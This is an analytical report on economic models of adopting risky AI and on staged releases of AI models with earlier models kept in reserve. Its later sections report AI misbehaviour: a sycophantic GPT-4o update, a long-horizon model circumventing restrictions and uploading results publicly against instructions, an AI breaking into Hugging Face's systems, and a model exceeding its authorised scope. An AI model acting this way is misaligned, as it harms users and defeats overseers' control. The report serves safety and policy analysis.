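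Adoption is gradual because k differs across sectors. If it were the same everywhere, all sectors should wait and then switch at the same moment. Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption allows more learning, but in their model society learns at the same rate whatever it does. Waiting helps by keeping sectors from getting stuck with the new technology before the news arrives. Waiting also doesn't slow progress, because the model assumes that the technology improves just as fast when nobody uses it.

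### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4% and a fallback that grows by 2% a year. The two technologies start equally productive. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The table applies their formula to two growth rates.

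| Year | Share of sectors that should use the new technology, if it grows by 2.6% a year | Share if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because the faster technology soon becomes much more productive than the fallback. But it should take 59 years to reach every sector, compared with 43 for the slower one.

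In year 20, in a sector where the damage would be twice the output, if the fallback produces 100, the slower technology produces 113, a gain of 13. Getting stuck with it has a yearly probability of about 0.2% and would mean a loss of about 13,000 in present value, so the expected loss is 27. The faster technology produces 143, a gain of 43, but getting stuck with it would mean a loss of about 77,000, so the expected loss is 161. The gain is more than three times as large, but the expected loss is almost six times as large. The sector should wait in both cases, but it is much further from adopting the faster technology.

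The loss grows so much because damage rises by 3.8% a year and the discount rate is 4%, so damage in the distant future counts nearly as much as damage today. The future benefits of a harmless technology also count for more, but society gives up only a small part of them by waiting a few years.

This result depends on the damage growing with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that faster growth speeds up adoption if the damage is a fixed amount. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the feared harms do grow with capability, because an AI that writes better can also produce more convincing disinformation.

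The illustration also excludes some forecast growth rates. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to yearly growth. In their example, adding more than 2 points would push growth above the discount rate. The value of all future output would then be infinite, and the model could not be used to compare plans.

### Learning by letting people use AI

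Gans's model has two periods. At full use, AI brings a benefit of b per period, but if it is harmful it also causes damage of d, which is larger than b. A planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that share. The planner therefore learns nothing without some use of AI, and full use shows for certain whether it is harmful.

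Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Let μ now be the probability that AI is harmful, and δ the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Full adoption is better than none if

b − μ·d + δ·(1 − μ)·b > 0

The first two terms are the expected payoff in the first period. The third is the expected benefit of keeping AI if no harm has appeared. Solving for μ gives

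μ < (1 + δ)·b / (d + δ·b)

(The draft of January 2024 has a minus sign in the denominator, but its proof leads to the plus sign.)

With b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt AI at any harm probability below 0.655. This matches the hospital's threshold belief of 0.345 (1 − 0.655) in the case where it could return freely and learn only through use. At a harm probability of 0.6, for example, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period and gains an average of 0.36 in the second, after discounting.

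The answer changes if researchers can discover the harm through what Gans calls "lab learning", which means studying AI for one period before its release. If their study always reveals whether AI is harmful, the planner can wait and get the gain of 0.36 without the loss of 0.2.

If adoption is also permanent, the planner should wait whenever the probability of harm is above 0.345. The hospital that would lose its standard drug while a trial abroad was due to report is in a similar position. This case is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's, and Gans agrees that the planner should delay.

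When adoption is permanent and harm can be discovered only through use, the planner should adopt AI across the whole economy if the probability of harm is below 0.345, and not at all if it is above about 0.545. Between those values, part of the economy should adopt AI while the rest keeps its fallback. The best share to adopt is 78% at a harm probability of 0.4 and 50% at 0.5. These figures were calculated for this report from the payoffs in Gans's model, because the formulas in the draft do not follow from those payoffs.

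The calculations support Gans's general conclusion for this case. An optimistic planner should adopt less AI at first than a planner who cannot learn at all, and a moderately pessimistic one should adopt more. In the published version, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by doing generally favours earlier adoption.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Each side acknowledges that harm could become known in the way the other assumes. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. In their 2023 working paper, they also say that they chose it mostly for simplicity. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and suggest future research on experiments in a few sectors.

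Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and buildings, but doubts that it can reveal how people will change their behaviour around AI. A trial in schools might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop later. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions use it.

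*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper by the journal that published it, concludes that there is no reason to delay adoption if only real use can reveal harm. This is too strong, because in Gans's model a planner should still hold back if harm is likely enough, or if adoption is permanent and the planner is not confident that AI is safe.

The two models also treat the first harm differently. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that can leave suffers no damage. In Gans's, the planner must bear one period of damage before withdrawing AI, as a hospital must bear the first breakdown. If d is 20 instead of 2, the highest acceptable harm probability falls from 0.655 to 0.091, and if d is 200, it falls to just under 0.01. Learning by using AI is therefore a poor plan when the first harm could be enormous.

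A company may accept a much higher risk than the limit for society, because others bear most of the harm. If d is 20 and the company would bear only a tenth of it, the company would adopt AI at harm probabilities up to 0.655, while the limit for society is 0.091.

Acemoglu and Lensman find a similar gap. In one example, a company bears damage of about 2.2 times its output, while society bears damage of 5 times that output. By their formula, companies would then adopt the slower of the two technologies in every sector after about 30 years instead of 43. Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use it.

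In practice, Gans may be closer to Acemoglu and Lensman than his model suggests. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that the consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse. He proposes small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them. But his model offers little support for small experiments, because a trial covering 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of revealing harm.

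Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make small trials more useful by assuming that the first testers provide the most information. If m people test a product, the probability of learning about its harms is

(m/M)^a

where M is the number of testers that makes learning certain and a is less than 1. Suppose that a is 0.5 and M is 1% of the population. A test on a quarter of 1% of the population then has a 50% chance of producing information, whereas in Gans's model the chance of revealing harm would be a quarter of 1%.

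Under Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, society should run the full 1% test if the expected later gain per member of the whole population is at least a fiftieth of the expected loss per tester. Even a product that looks quite harmful could meet this condition, as long as the developer can withdraw it afterwards. They cite the AI company Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a recent example of such a trial.

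### Rules before and after harm appears

Companies that do not bear the full harm from AI will tend to adopt it too soon, so governments may need to intervene. Governments can restrict or tax AI before anyone knows whether it is harmful, or make companies pay once harm appears.

Acemoglu and Lensman focus on rules that apply beforehand. In their model, the ideal policy is a separate tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage that its companies would otherwise ignore. Setting these taxes requires detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A uniform tax is simpler and can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt AI.

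A "regulatory sandbox" can change the order in which sectors adopt AI. In their version, sectors with low potential harm may use AI freely, while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind is always better than no regulation if companies bear less than the full damage. They are less hopeful about taxing companies after a disaster. By then, every sector that can stop using AI will already have stopped, so the tax would not change anyone's choice of technology. Companies also may not believe in advance that the government will impose the tax.

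Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues for making companies liable for the harm they cause, which he finds works better than prior restrictions in many cases. He considers two competing technologies, either of which may be harmful, and again assumes that only use reveals whether they are. If a government bans the leading technology, people may switch to one that has been used less and whose dangers are less well known. A company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to take the risk into account from the start, and can still go ahead if the benefits are large enough.

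He also finds that it can be right to put more research into a technology after discovering that it is harmful. Suppose the technology has benefits of 10 and harm of 15, and another advance would double the benefits to 20. The technology would then be worth using, so abandoning it now might be a mistake. This argument depends on the harm staying at 15. If harm grew in proportion to the benefits, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, it would reach 30 and the technology would still not be worth using.

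Guerreiro and colleagues object that liability fails if developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a developer must pay for all the harm its product causes, and the product would earn it 5 but might cause harm of 100. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 10%, so the expected harm is 10 and the product should stay off the market. If the developer puts the probability at 2%, it expects to pay only 2 and releases the product.

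The regulator could correct for this by taxing optimistic developers more, but it cannot observe what developers believe, and optimistic developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Insurers might have corrected for the developers' optimism by charging more for risky products, but Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers are trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

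Their own solution has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its product at once or has to test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. In their model, this leads to the best outcome for society even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes.

Guerreiro and colleagues define the best outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is justified and the regulator is too pessimistic, the two-stage rule will keep good products off the market. The rule also works only if withdrawing a product ends the harm. They treat permanent release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so a test has no value.

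They also describe a 2025 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo on sandboxes that limit how widely a firm can release its product and adjust the limit over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that these sandboxes are a robust policy for a regulator who does not know how firms learn about their products.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

To study how people discover harms, researchers could record how many people were using an AI product when each known harm became known, and whether earlier tests had found it. If harms appear at the same rate however many people use a product, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is better. If doubling the number of users doubles the rate, Gans's assumption is closer to the truth, and if most harms appear among the first few thousand users, small trials are the best way to learn. Popular products also attract more journalists and researchers, so a fair comparison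 would have to account for how hard people looked. The answer may also differ between harms. For example, a test could show that an AI gives dangerous medical advice long before anyone could tell whether it discourages students from learning.

Some harmful technologies have been easier to withdraw than others. Gans points out that governments got manufacturers to replace the refrigerant freon and leaded petrol once the harm was clear, although the alternatives cost more at the time. But drivers kept using petrol cars for decades after people knew that they polluted more than electric ones, and power companies kept building light-water nuclear reactors, a design first developed for submarines, although an alternative was probably safer. For AI, researchers could get a rough estimate of η, the chance of getting stuck, by studying schools and companies that stopped using a system and measuring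 how many people went back to their old methods.

They could find out who bears the harm by comparing what developers have paid in compensation with the total damage from past incidents. They could also ask developers and outside experts to predict a product's harms before its release, then check whose predictions were more accurate. If developers were no more optimistic than the facts justified, Guerreiro and colleagues' objection to liability would be much weaker.

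The size of the first serious harm is harder to estimate. Researchers can compare the damage from similar misuses of successive AI models to see whether it grows with capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. But they can learn little about a kind of disaster that has never happened from a long record of small incidents.

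## Releasing AI models in stages with an earlier model in reserve (2019 to 2026)

Companies that build AI models face a version of this choice with every new model. Most use staged deployment, in which a company lets its own staff use the model first, then a limited outside group, then everyone. At each stage, the company can continue the release, hold the model where it is, or move users back to an earlier one. That earlier model is the fallback, and the company usually knows it well because many people have already used it.

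Developers also run tests before each step, which they call evaluations, so some evidence about a new model arrives without ordinary use.

OpenAI released an early language model, GPT-2, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February and held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions during the year and the full model in November. Anyone could download these files and keep them, so each release was irreversible, like a dam in Arrow and Fisher's valley, although OpenAI could still stop before the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep most of their models on servers they control or rent, so they can replace a model for every user.

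### An update that OpenAI reversed within days

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company went ahead because its evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and trusted the good results over the testers' doubts.

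The trial with a small group measured whether users approved of the model. People often approve of a model that flatters them, so their approval was poor evidence that it didn't. A larger trial would have had the same weakness, and so would a release algorithm that expands each group as long as users' measured reactions stay good.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced OpenAI that the update was a mistake. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version. The switch took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The previous version was an almost ideal fallback because it had been in use only days before. Going back meant losing the update's intended improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data, at least for a while.

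OpenAI could not take back what the model had already told people. The company says the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people acted on such replies. Releasing a faulty model to all users for four days results in as many total hours of exposure as testing it on 1% of users for more than a year.

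OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also planned an extra test phase with volunteers.

### A fallback that users wanted back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, so users who disliked the new model could not return to the old one. Many of them complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

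No safety finding prompted either decision. OpenAI had underestimated the fallback's value because some users cared more about GPT-4o's familiar tone than about GPT-5's better test results. The company learned this only by removing GPT-4o. To restore it, OpenAI had to pay to run both models. Restoring it could not undo the days that users who relied on it had gone without it, though for most people this was a small loss.

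Users' attachment to an old model is not evidence that the model is safer. Some users liked GPT-4o for its warmth, a trait similar to the sycophancy that OpenAI had corrected in April 2025.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates users' attachment to the model, since most users did not pay for ChatGPT and so could not choose it. But such low use helps explain why a company eventually stops paying to keep an old model available.

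### Replacing a model for everyone or for one request

Anthropic had to withdraw a model for a different reason, a government order. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models were the fallback, and Willison (2026), a blog, quotes the company's statement that they would stay available.

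The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so customers could hardly have used the models' test results to predict the withdrawal. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because the models came back with new safeguards and different terms of access. The suspension also could not affect what people had already done with the models.

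A developer can also send individual requests to a different model while keeping the new one available to everyone. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied its launch, describes a router that chooses either a faster model or one that reasons longer for each request. Smaller versions handle requests after a user reaches a usage limit. This routing is mostly meant to speed up responses and reduce costs.

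Fable 5 also passed some requests to earlier models. The trade newsletter piece *Here's why Anthropic launched and shut down Claude Fable 5* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reported users' complaints that this happened without notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company reversed hidden limits on the model the day after launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden switching also spoils the evidence from a staged release, because users who do not know which model answered them cannot tell whether a bad reply came from the new one.

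Diverting individual requests to an old model preserves most of the new model's benefits, but only if a filter can recognise the dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the filter diverts 90% of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. About 100 dangerous requests still reach the new model, and about 11 in 12 diverted requests are harmless. If the old model is safe, withdrawing the new one from everyone would prevent the harm from those 100 requests, but it would also send another 989,000 harmless requests to a weaker model. That is worthwhile only if the harm from one dangerous request is more than about 9,900 times the benefit lost by diverting one harmless request.

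Withdrawing a whole model works even when nobody can yet describe its fault. A filter would not have solved the problem with GPT-4o in April 2025, because the fault appeared throughout ordinary conversations and OpenAI had no test that could have shown what a filter should detect.

### Trouble before release

The harm from sycophancy came after the model was released to the public, but a model that carries out long tasks without supervision can cause trouble while only employees are using it.

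OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to some of its staff and monitored it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's evaluations had missed this behaviour, so it paused access. Staff still had the earlier models to fall back on.

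OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the task. After losing the use of its new model for a time, the company restored limited access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, so it also interrupted some harmless work.

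OpenAI could not undo one of the model's actions. Staff had told the model to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it also uploaded them to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the upload, but other people had already seen the new method, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cite it. The method was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but OpenAI could not have recalled private data either if the upload had contained any.

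The evidence for restoring access was limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. This shows that the safeguards work on familiar failures. For unfamiliar ones, OpenAI's only evidence was several weeks without a serious circumvention. Even if serious circumventions still happened once every ten weeks on average, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in four weeks.

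OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The next day it announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The break-in happened during testing. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as models become more capable. A fallback gives outsiders little protection during internal testing, because the new model can harm them before it has any customers to move back to the earlier model.

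In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The fallback was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing earlier in September.

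Waiting cost OpenAI whatever the better model would have earned, but no customer had to switch back to the earlier model, because none had started using the better one. This is the main advantage of holding a model before release. When switching back is disruptive, a decision-maker should need more confidence to start than to continue, and a company that has not yet released a model is still deciding whether to start. The public also suffered no harm from a model that OpenAI would have had to recall.

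Outside researchers welcomed the decision but could not check it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. This warning also applies to the long-horizon model. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's in London, pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

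Baronchelli also raised a problem for staged deployment in general. His research suggests that tests on single AI agents cannot always predict how groups of them will behave, and that a group's size can change the outcome. If so, a limited release could go well and still reveal little about what happens when millions of people use the model.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced delays at several stages. Scripps News reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It had also postponed the full internal use of a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. After training any new frontier model, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before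 using it in research to make later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt.

Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers keep the current Claude models. These models are a strong fallback. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement.

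Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human intentions. It also wanted to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company cannot recall stolen weights, just as OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Anthropic plans to pause general release until it has better filters against misuse in single requests.

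Anthropic is using the delay to improve its safeguards. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and related problems, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Amodei described the delays as costly. In October he had written that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead over competitors.

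The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, so staff have less time to find faults while they use the model for other work. If a serious fault appeared once every 30 days on average, staff would have a 37% chance of seeing it within 14 days, an 86% chance within 60 days, and a 95% chance within 90 days. Amodei's stated aim is to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one, and even a 14-day wait helps a little with that. He calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

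Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training starts. It still accepts that a delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one to investors in October, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The condition for ending the delay is less clear. The VIETNARMS investigators wrote their stopping threshold into the trial's plan, but Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

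### What makes an earlier model worth keeping

A company can return to an earlier model only if it can still run that model. Keeping an old model running takes up computers that could serve a newer one, and staff have to maintain its safeguards. Companies avoid this upkeep, which is the kind Forand studied, by retiring old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could in principle bring a retired model back. But doing so for millions of people would probably take longer than the 24 hours OpenAI needed to restore a version it had only just replaced.

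Going back to an earlier model also disrupts customers' software. A business that builds a program on a particular model words its instructions to suit that model and checks the results, and it has to redo some of this work when it moves to a newer or an earlier model. The longer a new model stays in use, the more programs depend on it and the more disruptive it is to withdraw. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few businesses could have relied on it completely. A suspension after a year would have done much more damage. Customers can limit the damage by keeping their programs working with a second model, but they have to do the extra maintenance themselves.

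Competition lowers the value of the fallback even if the fallback itself does not change. Suppose that in the running example rivals' progress reduces the fallback's payoff by 5% per period. Its total value then falls from 10 to 1/(0.1 + 0.05), or about 6.7. At a belief of 0.4, committing permanently to the risky option is still worth 8, so the company would prefer that to keeping the fallback. The calculation assumes that rivals do not also reduce what the new model earns. If they did, the effect would be weaker.

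A rule that slowed every company would protect the fallback's value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes US legislation to limit the pace of the whole industry. He rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the proposal does not go far enough. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek that agreement.

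Investors also influence how much a company loses by waiting. Anthropic went public 11 days before announcing the pause, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares jumped on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7%, but notes that some funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining a major index. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors approve of caution.

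### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems, and improves the safeguards before expanding access. The company argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do, so testing has to be combined with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to roll back. The cases of GPT-4o and the long-horizon model support the claim about evaluations, since in both the evaluations missed a fault that became clear in use. With the long-horizon model, the approach worked roughly as intended, because OpenAI found the problem while few people had access.

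David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned and criticized this approach in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. He wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he demands that AI companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also says that before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that such systems make safe choices when nobody is watching.

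OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week before the essay appeared.

Both sides can accept that evaluations miss things, but they disagree about how bad the first serious failure could be. Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports. A fallback cannot prevent the first accident, so OpenAI's approach depends on small failures coming before large ones, with enough time for the company to react. The failures so far have served as such warnings, but that does not guarantee that the next one will be small. The break-in at Hugging Face was already more serious than an unwanted upload.

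One difficulty with Robinson's alternative is that aviation and nuclear engineering learned many of their lessons from disasters, some more than half a century ago, as Tom's Hardware observes. AI companies can adopt those industries' practices, such as building in several independent safeguards, but cannot rely on their records of what goes wrong, because AI may fail in other ways. Whether Robinson's demand for new science can be met also depends on how much people can learn about a technology's dangers without using it, a question on which Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman. Waiting could prevent a catastrophe if researchers can learn enough from today's models. If they need more capable ones, somebody would eventually have to run a small, closely guarded test.

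The two sides also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. In March 2025 OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as outsized relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had worked on that release, replied that the caution was justified and fully consistent with iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports his concern that OpenAI was leaning towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update a few weeks later, when the only evidence against it was that some testers felt it was slightly off. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI took on the burden of showing that the model met a standard, and held it back when it failed, before it had harmed any customers.
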